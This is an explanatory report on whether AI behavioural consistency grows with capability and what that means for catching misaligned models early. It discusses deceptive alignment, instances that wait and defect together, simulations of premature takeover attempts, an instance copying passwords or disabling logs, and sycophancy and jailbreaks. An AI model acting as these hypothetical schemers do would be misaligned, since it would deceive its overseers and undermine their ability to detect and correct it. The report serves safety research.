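# Whether more capable AI models behave more consistently across contexts

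## Why it matters whether an AI behaves the same everywhere

Behavioural consistency is the degree to which an AI model acts the same way across repeated runs, equivalent wordings and different contexts. This report mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A company trains such a model at great expense, fixes its weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds), and then runs many copies at the same time. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own prompt, tools and history. An instance's context is everything it receives besides its weights: instructions, task, tools, earlier conversation, and any sign of who is watching.

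People want AI systems to behave consistently because a tool that works one day and fails the next is hard to rely on. But research on AI safety also raises the concern that consistency might make a misaligned model, meaning one with goals that conflict with those of the people responsible for it, harder to catch. If the model behaved unevenly, some instance might act against its overseers too early and fail, alerting them while they could still retrain the model or withdraw it. Instances that all behaved alike might all wait to act until they would succeed.

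Researchers disagree about how long this protection will last as models improve. Some expect behavior to vary less as capability grows, because a system must stop working against itself to pursue goals effectively. Others expect much of the variation to persist even in very capable systems, because their abilities will still be uneven and their behavior will still depend on instructions and circumstances.

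### Acting too soon

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes an imagined model, Alex, that understands it is a machine-learning system and can reason about its training and its designers' psychology. As long as humans are in control, Alex earns the most reward by always appearing safe while secretly manipulating people in some cases, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that it has good goals.

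A model of this kind that wanted to escape human control would have to choose when to try. A failed attempt would expose it, but waiting is also risky, because developers may replace it or a rival AI may act first. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that classic analyses of AI risk rely on the assumption that AIs could take over the world very easily and by many paths. Without that assumption, the trade-offs an AI faces become substantially more complex, and some instances may misjudge them.

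A misaligned AI instance might act against its overseers before it could succeed, a mistake called premature defection. The heterogeneity safeguard is the hope that differences among instances and versions will lead some misaligned ones to make this mistake and reveal themselves. Writers on AI risk call the resulting alarm a "warning shot".

Suppose a developer has ten thousand instances of one model working in different firms, and all of them would sabotage their overseers if they had a safe opportunity. One instance, in a bank's software department, misjudges how closely the bank logs its actions and tries to copy passwords. The bank's security staff catch it and tell the developer. Because the other 9,999 instances run on the same weights, the developer now has reason to distrust all of them. Detecting the problem this way requires instances that differ enough for one to slip but are similar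 enough for its slip to be evidence about the rest. It also requires people who notice the slip, don't dismiss it as a bug, and still have the power to act on it.

### The case for expecting silence

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, argued that people should not expect such a warning. Much of the debate at the time concerned the speed of "takeoff", the period in which AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. Hubinger thought speed mattered less than homogeneity, or how similar the AIs of that period would be, especially in their alignment.

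Hubinger's reasons were mainly economic. Training an advanced model will cost vastly more than running it, so whoever has one will run many copies and adapt them lightly to each job. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to build their own. The few that do build, such as a government unwilling to depend on a rival state's AI, will copy the method that already worked, because a failed training run is very expensive. Developers will also use the first advanced AI to help build its successors, often by training the same model further, and the successors will tend to inherit its alignment, good or bad. More reckless developers will build their own systems once costs have fallen, but Hubinger expected those systems to be too far behind the most advanced ones to pose an existential threat.

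He concluded that aligned and misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist side by side. The bad case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it has worked out that good behaviour protects its real goals. If the first advanced system is deceptive and its developers miss this, its copies can easily coordinate, wait for the best moment and defect together, after which recovery may be impossible. If AIs' goals are more varied, a deceptive AI that is unsure of its strength may have to act early and risk failure, because a rival with other goals could act first or replace it. AIs that share the same goals mostly don't face this pressure.

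Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disputed much of this in the comments. He expected AI systems to share algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning data, which is used to adapt a trained model to a particular use, and he thought alignment depended significantly on fine-tuning. He still expected systems to end up similarly aligned, but because people would work to make them safe. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough to do every task, fine-tuning mostly directs it to a particular task and leaves its underlying aims unchanged. Shah also doubted that similarity would lead to coordination, since humans are built very similarly and still fail to strike bargains, and even exact copies can come into conflict if each cares about itself in particular.

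Shah and Hubinger disagreed most sharply about how homogeneity affects the chance of a warning. Shah listed several ways a warning could arrive. An AI might be so incompetent that it does something plainly bad before anyone could sensibly call it aligned or misaligned. It might bungle a deceptive plan, or try a plan with poor odds because it knows its replacement is coming. A human or another AI might convincingly demonstrate the misalignment. Shah thought homogeneity lowers only the chance that another AI exposes the problem, unless the AIs' combined ability jumps suddenly from hopeless to sufficient. Hubinger thought it also lowers the chance of a bungled plan, since a coordinated defection is harder to mess up, and of a desperate one, since the replacement would probably have similar goals.

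Another commenter offered a version of Hubinger's argument that needs no sudden jump. An AI's abilities to take over, to deceive and to judge whether a takeover would work can all grow gradually. If deception and judgement mature first, the AI will first attempt a takeover only when it is likely to succeed. Shah accepted that this might hold for attempts to take over the world, but he expected smaller deceptions well before then, such as an AI tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money. Assuming that progress is smooth and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AIs could do the damage in question, he later gave a 90% chance to an incident comparable to things the law punishes, 60% to a major one that would be huge news, and 20% to a failed attempt to take over the world.

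Hubinger and Shah disagreed partly because they used words differently. Hubinger counted only obvious real-world harm from a deployed model, while Shah also counted deception that researchers catch in the laboratory. Hubinger's premises about copying fit the economics of the industry fairly well, since a few firms train the largest models and most others rent them. The inference that models with the same weights will behave the same way is weaker. Two instances of one model can receive very different contexts, and the cost of training does not show how much that changes their behavior.

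### The case for expecting an early blunder

The blog post *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) argues for the opposite expectation. It predicts that if many AIs plot against humanity, some of them will be foolish, and those will act before the others. The name comes from a video of the online game World of Warcraft, in which a group plans an attack at length until one player, Leeroy, charges in early and gets everyone killed.

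titotal makes the point with a simulation of a thousand such AIs. Each estimates T, the number of years of preparation it needs for, say, an 80% chance of victory, and attacks when that time is up. The correct answer is ten years. The estimates follow a normal distribution around ten with a standard deviation of two, so most of the plotters are about right. Humanity learns of the danger, however, at the lowest of the thousand estimates. In repeated simulations the first attack most often came at about 3.8 years, and never anywhere close to ten. With ten plotters the most likely time moved to 7.5 years. Only with three did a properly prepared first attack become a real possibility. The pattern is easy to check by hand: each plotter has an even chance of guessing ten or more, so all three do so one time in eight, and all ten about one time in a thousand.

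Another simulation releases the AIs one after another over five years. Better versions need less time to prepare a successful attack (the true requirement falls from ten years to one) and estimate that time more accurately (the standard deviation falls from three years to one). Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. titotal also found that the AIs win if releases stretch over fifty years and the time needed falls from a hundred years to one, because the early, less competent AIs are still preparing when a competent successor arrives. Lowering the initial requirement to seventy years made the first attack premature again.

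titotal labels all of this speculation, and the result leans heavily on the independence of the estimates. A thousand copies of one model with the same information might produce nearly the same estimate. The crowd would then count as a single plotter, as likely to be late as early. titotal's answer is to deny the likeness: the post anticipates thousands of very different AIs from very different training conditions, with enough irrational ones among them to spoil any conspiracy. In the simulation with successive releases, moreover, the early attack comes from weak versions. Improvement in judgement is an input there, so the simulation cannot show whether strong models stay erratic.

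An AI might also wait to act against its overseers until it was almost certain of success. titotal accepts that some would wait but doubts that all would, since a weak AI that expects to be replaced has reason to gamble. The evidence that AIs will remain foolish is weaker. It consists largely of errors by early versions of ChatGPT and examples of brilliant people with odd beliefs, such as a Nobel laureate in physics who believed in psychokinesis. These are lapses of competence and judgement, and a model could have many of them while its willingness to act against its overseers stayed the same. titotal adds that a well-meaning AI could cause alarm by mistake, like a military drone that confuses paintball players with soldiers. Such an accident might well lead to regulation, but it would not reveal a hidden plot in another system.

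### Where the variation comes from

The differences that both sides argue about have identifiable sources in a language model, and the most basic is random sampling. The model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "approve" has a probability of 0.9 and "refuse" has 0.1, the model will refuse the same request about one time in ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more likely tokens. Scatter is the variation in a model's output when it gets exactly the same input again.

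Context-driven variation follows a change in the input, whether or not the change should matter. Wording can shift the probabilities of a model's outputs even when the meaning stays the same. Task and role shift them further. An instance told to act as a strict auditor will read an invoice differently from one told to act as a friendly helper, and an instance with access to a bank account faces choices that a plain chatbot never does. These differences grow over a long run because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so one chance choice can affect everything after it. After several hours of work, an instance has a history that no other instance shares.

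Trained versions of a model differ in their weights. Developers regularly replace their models and fine-tune variants for particular jobs, and changing the data, the feedback or even the random starting point can make two versions behave differently. Shah was thinking of differences in fine-tuning when he questioned Hubinger's conclusion. titotal counts successive releases, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as separate potential plotters.

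### What "consistent" can mean

Suppose an online shop uses an AI assistant to answer its email. The shop gives refunds for thirty days after purchase, and a customer writes on day thirty-three asking for one.

Suppose the assistant receives that same email twenty times, with the same instructions, and refuses to pay eighteen times but pays twice. The input didn't change, so the inconsistency comes from random variation between runs.

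The customer could have stated the same facts in a pleading tone instead of a curt one, or in Spanish. An assistant that always refuses to pay when the email is curt and always pays when it is pleading gives the same answer each time it sees the same email, but it is still inconsistent across wordings that mean the same thing.

The assistant might instead do the same job for a furniture shop, gain the power to issue payments itself, or find a line in the email suggesting that its developer is running a test. Some changes should alter the answer. For example, a furniture shop with a sixty-day rule should pay. The hint of a test should make no difference. Anyone who measures consistency across settings therefore has to decide first which cases deserve the same treatment.

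Finally, the assistant may behave inconsistently over one long task. While working through four hundred emails in one session, it might refuse late claims all morning but pay them by evening, perhaps because the shop's policy is now far back in its history, or because it has begun to imitate its own recent replies. A test with single emails would miss this.

A wrong refund can also have different causes. The assistant may have miscounted the days, which is a failure of competence. It may give the customer's wishes more weight than the shop's rules, which is a matter of values. Or it may know the rule and break it only when it sees no sign of supervision, in which case its conduct varies. The heterogeneity safeguard depends on conduct, specifically on whether some instance acts against its overseers at a bad moment, and a model that never miscounts could still vary in this way. Hubinger's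 deceptive AI has the same goals in every copy and on every day, but its behaviour changes completely once its odds of success are good enough.

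## The case that capability brings consistency

Hubinger expected AIs to behave alike because so many of them would be copies. An older view is that an AI becomes more consistent just by becoming better at what it does. An agent whose preferences conflict wastes resources, and one that drifts from its goal cannot finish a long task. A mind able to reflect may notice conflicts among its aims and settle them. Developers also work toward consistency because they don't want erratic products. These arguments support different conclusions, only some of which concern whether a misaligned AI would reveal its misalignment.

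### Paying to go round in circles

Suppose an AI agent books hotels for a traveller and compares them two at a time on whichever quality differs most. It prefers the station hotel to the park hotel because the station hotel is closer to the traveller's meeting. It prefers the park hotel to the harbour hotel because the park hotel is quieter, and the harbour hotel to the station hotel because the harbour hotel has better rooms. Changing a booking costs €10, and the agent considers each of these improvements worth the fee.

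The traveller starts with a room at the station and €100. The agent pays €10 to swap the station for the harbour, €10 to swap the harbour for the park, and €10 to swap the park for the station. The traveller now has the original room back and only €70. Because the agent's preferences haven't changed, it will keep swapping, and the money will be gone after ten swaps.

Philosophers call this a money pump. It cannot work on an agent that gives each hotel a single score and always picks the one with the higher score, because station would have to score above park, park above harbour, and harbour above station, which is impossible. When outcomes are uncertain, the same idea leads to expected utility. The agent multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. The argument for consistency is that a capable AI will not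 waste resources, so its choices will come to fit one stable set of scores.

A real system won't become coherent unless something pushes it to. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways this might happen. The agent could notice that its inconsistent preferences are wasteful and revise them. Its makers, or the training process, could favour less wasteful versions. Or coherent agents could outcompete wasteful ones.

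Training can make a language model less likely to act on circular preferences. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score is the money left at the end, an attempt that goes once round the hotels earns 70 and one that keeps the first room earns 100, so training makes the swaps rarer. But this works only if the losses occur during training. If the training tasks never offer all three hotels to the same traveller, the circular preference loses no money, so training doesn't remove it. Training might also produce a simpler fix, such as a habit of never changing a booking twice, which would stop most of the loss but leave the preferences circular.

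### What the argument leaves open

Rohin Shah, who also disputed Hubinger's conclusions, objected that avoiding this kind of waste does not make an agent pursue goals in any recognisable way. As Grace reconstructs his argument, any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches on the floor perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever twitch it makes after each possible history of the world, and 0 to everything else. An observer also cannot prove waste from behaviour alone. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where they began, but the airline hasn't tricked them, because they wanted the trip. The hotel agent might likewise value the rebooking itself. Knowing only that an AI maximises expected utility therefore isn't enough to predict what it will do, or whether it will do similar things in similar situations.

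Grace accepts the logical point but thinks the important question is which behaviour becomes more likely. The agent's internal preferences matter here, as well as its observable actions. In one of her examples, an assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week, pays $2 more to add morning classes, then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week, and the extra dollar buys only morning classes that its user can't attend. Somebody could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But if the assistant only wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change, and its later behaviour will differ.

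Grace also expects such repairs to be modest. Suppose an agent sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes fifteen. It is more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve than to start valuing one particular sequence of trades. It will also pursue balls more effectively, because its trades will no longer work against each other. This seems a fair answer to the twitching robot, which few training processes would produce. Grace doesn't claim that the pressure is strong. Humans still make incoherent choices after hundreds of thousands of years, and a system without anything like preferences may not be subject to it at all.

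Another of Grace's examples limits the argument more severely. Suppose an agent values red balls at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. Grace points out that this agent faces no obvious internal pressure to change, because it is coherent and simply cares what day it is. A model that tells the truth to doctors and lies to journalists could be coherent in the same way. Even if training removed every circular preference, a model could still treat two contexts quite differently, because its stable scores could depend on the context.

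A further objection is that an agent may be unable to rank some options. The best-known theorem in this area, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent acts as an expected-utility maximiser exactly when its preferences meet certain conditions. One of these is completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. The theorem does not show that an agent without complete preferences will lose money, so that claim needs a separate argument.

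Being indifferent between two options differs from having no ranking of them. An agent that is indifferent between two hotels will choose whichever becomes €1 cheaper. But an agent may have no ranking between a hotel and a lakeside campsite, and might still have none after a €1 discount on either. Suppose this agent has a hotel room with breakfast. It swaps the room for the campsite, then the campsite for the same room without breakfast, since each time it doesn't consider the new option worse than the one it gives up. It now has something plainly worse than it had at the start.

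But the agent doesn't have to make both swaps. It can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping the hotel with breakfast for the campsite, it refuses to swap the campsite for the hotel without breakfast. It has lost nothing by its own standards, and it still doesn't rank hotels against campsites.

Defenders of the money-pump argument reply that an agent like this will look more like an ordinary maximiser as its past choices accumulate, because each choice restricts what it can accept later. That may be right for a single long-lived agent, but it does not make separate instances agree. Suppose two instances with identical preferences each choose between a hotel with breakfast and a campsite with a boat. Neither can rank the two, so each picks at random, and one takes the hotel while the other takes the campsite. The hotel then stops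 serving breakfast, the campsite loses its boat, and both instances may switch for free. The instance at the campsite refuses the hotel because it turned down a better version of that hotel earlier. The instance at the hotel refuses the campsite for the same reason. The two instances now make opposite choices despite having the same preferences and options, and neither loses anything by its choice.

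### Long tasks

People who expect consistency to grow with ability often argue instead from the demands of long projects. Suppose an AI agent has to move a bank's payment software to a new system in three hundred steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs an error, it will complete the whole job about 5% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 74% of the time. To have an even chance, it must average no more than about one error in 430 steps. An agent that forgot its goal halfway through, or kept reversing its own design decisions, would almost certainly fail.

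AI companies train models to act consistently over long tasks. They want models that can work for hours or days without supervision, which requires keeping to a plan, and they treat the length of the tasks a model can finish as a measure of its progress. The argument therefore doesn't rely on consistency emerging by accident, or on how language models in particular behave. That consistency could come from larger models, further training, extra software around the model, or a different kind of AI.

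Ability and steadiness are separable in principle. An AI could learn more mathematics, medicine and law every year, and solve more short problems, without ever learning to break an unfamiliar problem into parts and keep track of them. It would outperform most people on most tests and still fail at long projects. But this possibility is weak evidence about what future models will be like, because the industry is deliberately trying to build steadier models.

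Most real work allows errors to be fixed, but the calculation above treats them as final. Suppose the agent still gets 1% of steps wrong, but its tests catch nine out of ten errors and it fixes those. Then only one step in a thousand goes wrong permanently, and the agent's chance of success rises from 5% to 74%. It still makes mistakes as often as before, but it succeeds more often because it checks its work. Ability on long tasks is therefore good evidence that an agent reaches the required result fairly reliably, but weaker evidence that it gets there the same way each time.

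Steadiness within one run can even increase the differences between runs. Suppose the bank's instructions do not say whether to move old payment records along with the software. At step five, one instance decides to move them and another to leave them behind. Forgetful agents might drift between the two choices, but steady agents will keep to theirs for the remaining 295 steps and deliver two very different systems. The same could happen with a more troubling choice. If a steady instance concluded early on that its overseers were an obstacle, it would keep acting on that conclusion, while another instance of the same model might never reach it.

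### Minds that tidy up their aims

An AI might also become more consistent if it can think about what it wants, an ability that neither money pumps nor long tasks require. Richard Ngo's essay *Value systematization* describes a process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. Similarly, physicists now treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians begin with much the same moral intuitions as everybody else but end up caring mainly about maximising welfare, and they try to derive their other values from that.

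Simplifying an agent's values gives it clearer answers in new situations, but can require it to abandon things it used to care about. Ngo calls the wish to keep existing values "conservatism." Utilitarians sacrifice much of their conservatism for simplicity, more than most people are willing to give up.

Ngo expects an advanced AI to begin with a mixture of values that its training happened to reward. Some would be values people generally approve of, such as honesty and obedience. Others, such as curiosity or an interest in access to more tools, would be values people approve of only in some contexts. Still others would be values people dislike but reward by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy without deserving it. While the AI has this mixture, extreme misbehaviour would conflict with many of its values at once. Ngo expects the undesirable values to affect its behaviour only rarely, mostly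 where the desirable ones matter little.

He worries that the AI will later merge these values into something broader. Curiosity, an interest in tools and a habit of stockpiling resources might become a general desire for power. A better outcome is also possible, in which obedience and human morality merge into a desire to do what people would want under ideal conditions. Training could cause either change because neural networks tend to favour simple solutions that cover many cases. A model might also reason through a conflict between two aims during a task, and further training might then build its conclusion into the weights.

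This change matters for early exposure because it might not show in the AI's behavior. Ngo thinks the shift could be as slight as good conduct turning from an end into a means. An AI that used to value honesty for its own sake might stay honest because honesty now helps it gain power. The small lapses that revealed its worse values when its values were still a loose mixture might also stop, since the AI would now have a single reason to avoid them all.

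But an agent can resolve a conflict between its values without simplifying them. The shop assistant in the earlier example might value both following the shop's rules and being kind to customers, and so hesitate over a refund request on day thirty-three. It could adopt a broad principle, such as doing what the shop's owner would want, or it could add an exception, such as refunding late requests when the customer was in hospital. Human experts often develop in the second way. Chess players start by learning fixed values for the pieces, and by the time they are masters they have learned how much those values depend on the position. If AIs develop the same way, reflection will make their behavior more sensitive to context.

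Ngo argues that a patchwork of rules leaves gaps. He compares it to religious scholars endlessly arguing over how each rule in a scripture applies to each feature of modern life. An agent that has to work out its values case by case is slow and has no settled answer when two rules clash. This argument is persuasive for unfamiliar situations, but in familiar ones a long list of exceptions can make conduct as predictable as a single principle would.

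Ngo himself describes forces that work against systematization. An AI that values acquiring resources in general might be trained further in a setting where money is the only resource. If valuing money is simpler, the broader value could disappear. Ngo calls this value concretization and suggests that it might help keep AIs honest, because training might remove the extra complexity of a hidden goal that rarely affects what an AI does. He also thinks that AIs may systematize their values less than people do. Artificial networks face looser limits on size and data than human brains, so they have less need to simplify their values. Even people systematize only some of their values, and few feel an urge to derive their taste in food from first principles.

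All of this is conjecture about future systems. The closest Ngo comes to an example from AI research is grokking, in which a network that seems to have stopped improving in training suddenly gets much better at cases it hasn't seen. Grokking shows that networks can replace many case-specific answers with a general rule. But it involves skills, and an AI's values might not follow the same pattern.

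### Training for uniform conduct

Grace's agent with the Tuesday prices has no internal reason to change, but its owner has a reason to change it. Someone who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball will not want an assistant that pays $15 because it is Tuesday. Similarly, companies that sell AI models don't want a model to give a correct medical answer to one user and a false one to another who hinted at the answer they wanted.

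Researchers call that failure sycophancy. In a related failure, called a jailbreak, a model refuses a harmful request when a user asks directly but grants it when the user wraps it in a story or a role-play. In both cases, the model's behavior changes with context that shouldn't matter. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat them as a single problem. They train a model to respond to the wrapped prompt as it would to the same prompt without the wrapping. The model's own response to the unwrapped prompt serves as the target, so nobody has to write the ideal answer.

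One of their preliminary experiments shows how directly an irrelevant cue can affect a model. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model avoided that answer 49% of the time. They then recorded the model's internal activity on the same questions without the suggestion, and substituted that activity while the model read the version with the suggestion. This raised the figure to 86%.

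That substitution needs a clean copy of every prompt, which a company doesn't have once customers are using the model. Irpan and colleagues therefore tested two ways of training a model to be consistent without it. One trains the model's written answers to match those it gives to clean prompts, and the other does the same with its internal activity. Both methods made Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic by about the same amount, but training on written answers worked better against jailbreaks.

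A weakness of training on written answers is that the model may learn the wording of the examples instead of the general lesson. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, try to avoid this by having the model learn from its own current mistakes. They begin with two copies of one model, a "student" that will change and a "teacher" that stays fixed. The student gets a question with a misleading hint, such as a claim that the answer is C. The teacher gets the question without it. The student writes an answer, and for each token in that answer the software compares the probabilities that the two copies gave it:

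difference = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

Suppose the student gave "C" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.1. The difference between the natural logarithms is about 1.8, so training makes the student less likely to write "C" after that hint. If the student instead wrote "D", which it gave a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave 0.8, the difference is about −1.4, and training makes "D" more likely. When both copies assign the same probabilities, the hint no longer affects the student's probabilities, so there is nothing left to correct.

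To reduce sycophancy, Han and colleagues trained three openly available models on 14,222 pairs of questions and tested them on 6,000 other pairs. Before training, the models picked the wrong answer the user had suggested 15.4% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's written answers reduced this to 11.2%, and the new method reduced it to 8.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning also had a side effect, which in one case lowered a model's score on a mathematics test by 28 points. The new method largely avoided this.

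The remaining 8.1% somewhat overstates the hint's influence, since a model that doesn't know an answer will sometimes pick the user's wrong option regardless of the hint. The models were also fairly small, and the test questions had the same format as the training questions. Still, the result shows that a developer can cut one kind of context-driven variation roughly in half by training against it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to more parts of a model's internal computation and to other failures, including attacks that use earlier messages to give the model a harmful persona.

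These results support the idea that developers can make models more consistent, but not that capability does so by itself. Irpan and colleagues cite earlier research in which sycophancy increased with model size. More capable models may be more consistent mainly because their developers have more reason, and better tools, to make them so.

The method also has a limit that matters a great deal for deceptive models. It corrects differences between a model's responses to two prompts, so someone has to think of the pair, and the model has to respond well to one of them. Irpan and colleagues note that consistency training doesn't teach a model any new good behaviour. If a deceptive model behaves well on both prompts because it is waiting for a better opportunity, its answers match and the training doesn't change its plans. The training may also remove the careless lapses under odd prompts that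 would otherwise have raised suspicion.

### Competence, values or conduct

The long-task argument is probably the best supported of the four, but it predicts consistent competence, which bears on early exposure only indirectly. A more competent AI would make fewer blunders in a plot against its overseers and might judge its chances better, but its competence does not settle whether it wants to plot. A bank's software agent could complete every job flawlessly in every branch and still have different aims when it works with different tools.

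If money pumps and reflection work as their defenders expect, each agent will have fewer conflicts among its own values. Whether instances of a model will then share the same values depends on when those conflicts are resolved. If they are resolved in training, the result is in the weights and every instance gets it. If an instance resolves them by reasoning during a long task, the result stays in that instance's history, and another instance with different experiences may resolve them differently.

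Consistency training acts directly on behaviour, which is what the heterogeneity safeguard depends on. So far, though, it has made behaviour uniform only across the cues researchers chose to train against, such as a user's stated opinion. Other kinds of differences could lead one misaligned instance to act too early. For example, one instance may have found a way to switch off the logs that record its actions, while another has only been told that nobody reads them. Even with identical values and excellent judgement, the two would have reason to act differently.

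## The case that capable models stay variable

Consistency training works on cues that someone has already thought of. Some researchers doubt that greater capability will make models consistent when they meet other cues, and a few expect it to make them less consistent. They argue that a more capable system has more ways to undermine its own efforts, that its skills will keep developing unevenly, and that a model that understands its situation better has more reason to behave differently in different situations.

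### The hot mess theory

In a 2023 essay, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory. He was arguing against a familiar story about AI risk, in which a company tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible and the AI becomes capable enough to overthrow governments and cover the Earth in paperclip factories. Such an AI would have to be what he called "supercoherent", meaning that it pursued one goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. He doubted this because humans, apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, constantly sabotage their own plans and change their minds about what they want.

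Sohl-Dickstein's main reason was that a more complex system has more ways to defeat its own purpose. A thermostat has few, because it can only turn the heating on or off. A household assistant that manages the heating, the shopping and the travel bookings can order a week's food the day before the family goes on holiday. Keeping every action in line with one goal therefore constrains the assistant much more than the thermostat. Sohl-Dickstein thought the language models of the time were consistent with this argument. Their unexpected behaviour almost never served some other clear goal, and a small change in the wording or the random seed could alter what they did.

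*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, 2026) restated the argument in terms of dynamical systems. A dynamical system is anything whose present state determines, perhaps with some randomness, its next state. A language model is one, because the text so far determines the probabilities of the next token. An optimiser is a dynamical system whose steps keep improving some fixed score. Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model isn't naturally an optimiser and has to learn to act like one. The number of constraints this involves often grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary.

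A row of lamps roughly illustrates that growth. Three lamps have eight possible on-off arrangements, and twenty have 1,048,576. A system that reliably turns on all twenty has to make a helpful move from every arrangement.

Errors can also build up over a run. If a ship drifts about one kilometre to the left or right of its route at random every hour, it will typically be about ten kilometres off after a hundred hours. Some of the errors cancel, so the typical deviation grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the crew corrects a tenth of the deviation every hour, it levels off at about 2.3 kilometres. An optimiser makes this kind of correction, while a system that just continues from its current position does not. In experiments, Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned, though model size had no such steady effect.

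### Rare, like everything useful

The paper also makes the bolder claim that optimisers of a fixed score have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. Roughly, a system picked at random would have no chance of being one, just as a dart thrown at random has no chance of landing on one exact point. A critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, quotes a reply from the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, which argues that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic, yet language models do both. Developers use a training process that pushes hard toward useful behaviour rather than picking systems at random.

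A member of the research team agreed and said the point was that developers have to work for almost every property they want, including steady pursuit of a goal. Companies work hard to reduce their models' errors. The team wanted to know whether a powerful but imperfect model, when it still fails, will be pursuing the wrong outcome or no consistent outcome.

This answer defends only a much weaker version of the argument. If steadiness is one more thing that takes training, then it depends on how hard developers train for it, and they already train hard for long tasks. Counting constraints can also exaggerate the difficulty. The rule "switch on any lamp that is off" gives a helpful move in all but one of the million arrangements, and in that one every lamp is already on. Training doesn't have to cover each case separately if the model learns a rule like this. Nobody knows whether there is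 an equally simple rule for acting well in a bank or a hospital, or whether a model would learn it through training, so the question has to be settled by experiment rather than mathematics.

### What the survey measured

In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein ran a small survey to test his theory. He recruited fourteen acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both, all of whom had a PhD or were working on one. Four of them listed a total of sixty machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all sixty by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell any of them what he was testing.

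Within each group that Sohl-Dickstein compared (living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models), the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The models also ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence. The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their rankings of coherence often differed wildly. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive, and he recognised that the raters might have mistaken complexity for confusion. For example, crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, and people may simply understand less of what crows do.

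The question could be read in different ways because it asked both how well a single fixed goal could explain the entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. Someone who is good at raising children, running a business and playing the cello would score low on the first measure and high on the second. A sea anemone might rank highly mainly because it does so little.

The LessWrong critique objects that if the survey shows anything, it is that coherence as the raters understood it has nothing to do with an agent's capacity to harm others. One commenter imagines a civilisation of orcas, which would be much safer living beside nematodes (tiny worms) than beside humans, even if the nematodes were more coherent. The orcas would be even less safe beside an AI much cleverer than humans.

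The same commenter suggests that people use "coherence" in two senses. Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is how much the agent can coordinate at all. Google has vastly more absolute coherence now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it probably had more relative coherence then, because a handful of people in one room seldom duplicate each other's work. A student who memorises a few theorems without connecting them to the rest of what they know also becomes better at mathematics but less coherent in the relative sense.

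Sohl-Dickstein had anticipated part of this objection. He suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently, and he believed experiments could show whether real systems follow this pattern. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently would have an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% coherently would reach 30. The second agent is much more effective despite being much less coherent, so even if his theory is right, cleverer systems aren't necessarily less dangerous.

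The theory could still matter for whether an AI's plot is exposed early. How much damage an AI can do depends on how much it can coordinate, but a plot can fail because of its least coordinated part. A company with fifty thousand employees can do far more than a start-up, but it also has far more people who might leak its plans. Similarly, an AI strong enough to threaten its developers might have instances that don't keep to the plan. The comparison is imperfect because employees leak partly out of their own interests, and copies of one model may not have separate interests.

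Sohl-Dickstein drew a more hopeful conclusion. He wrote that a subtly misaligned but supercoherent model might seem cooperative until the moment it turned on people, whereas incoherence "will be obvious at every stage of development". But developers would only see that the model is erratic. Those who see odd behaviour every week get used to it, and they might dismiss a real attempt at sabotage as another bug. Sohl-Dickstein also allowed that the pattern could break down, because a sufficiently intelligent system might examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent. He thought people should treat it as a warning sign if measurements ever showed intelligence and coherence rising together.

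### Uneven skills

A model's behaviour can also vary because its abilities do. Researchers call an AI jagged when it does very well at some tasks and badly at others that look no harder to people. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner recalls that in 2024 the best models got about half of a set of PhD-level questions right but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

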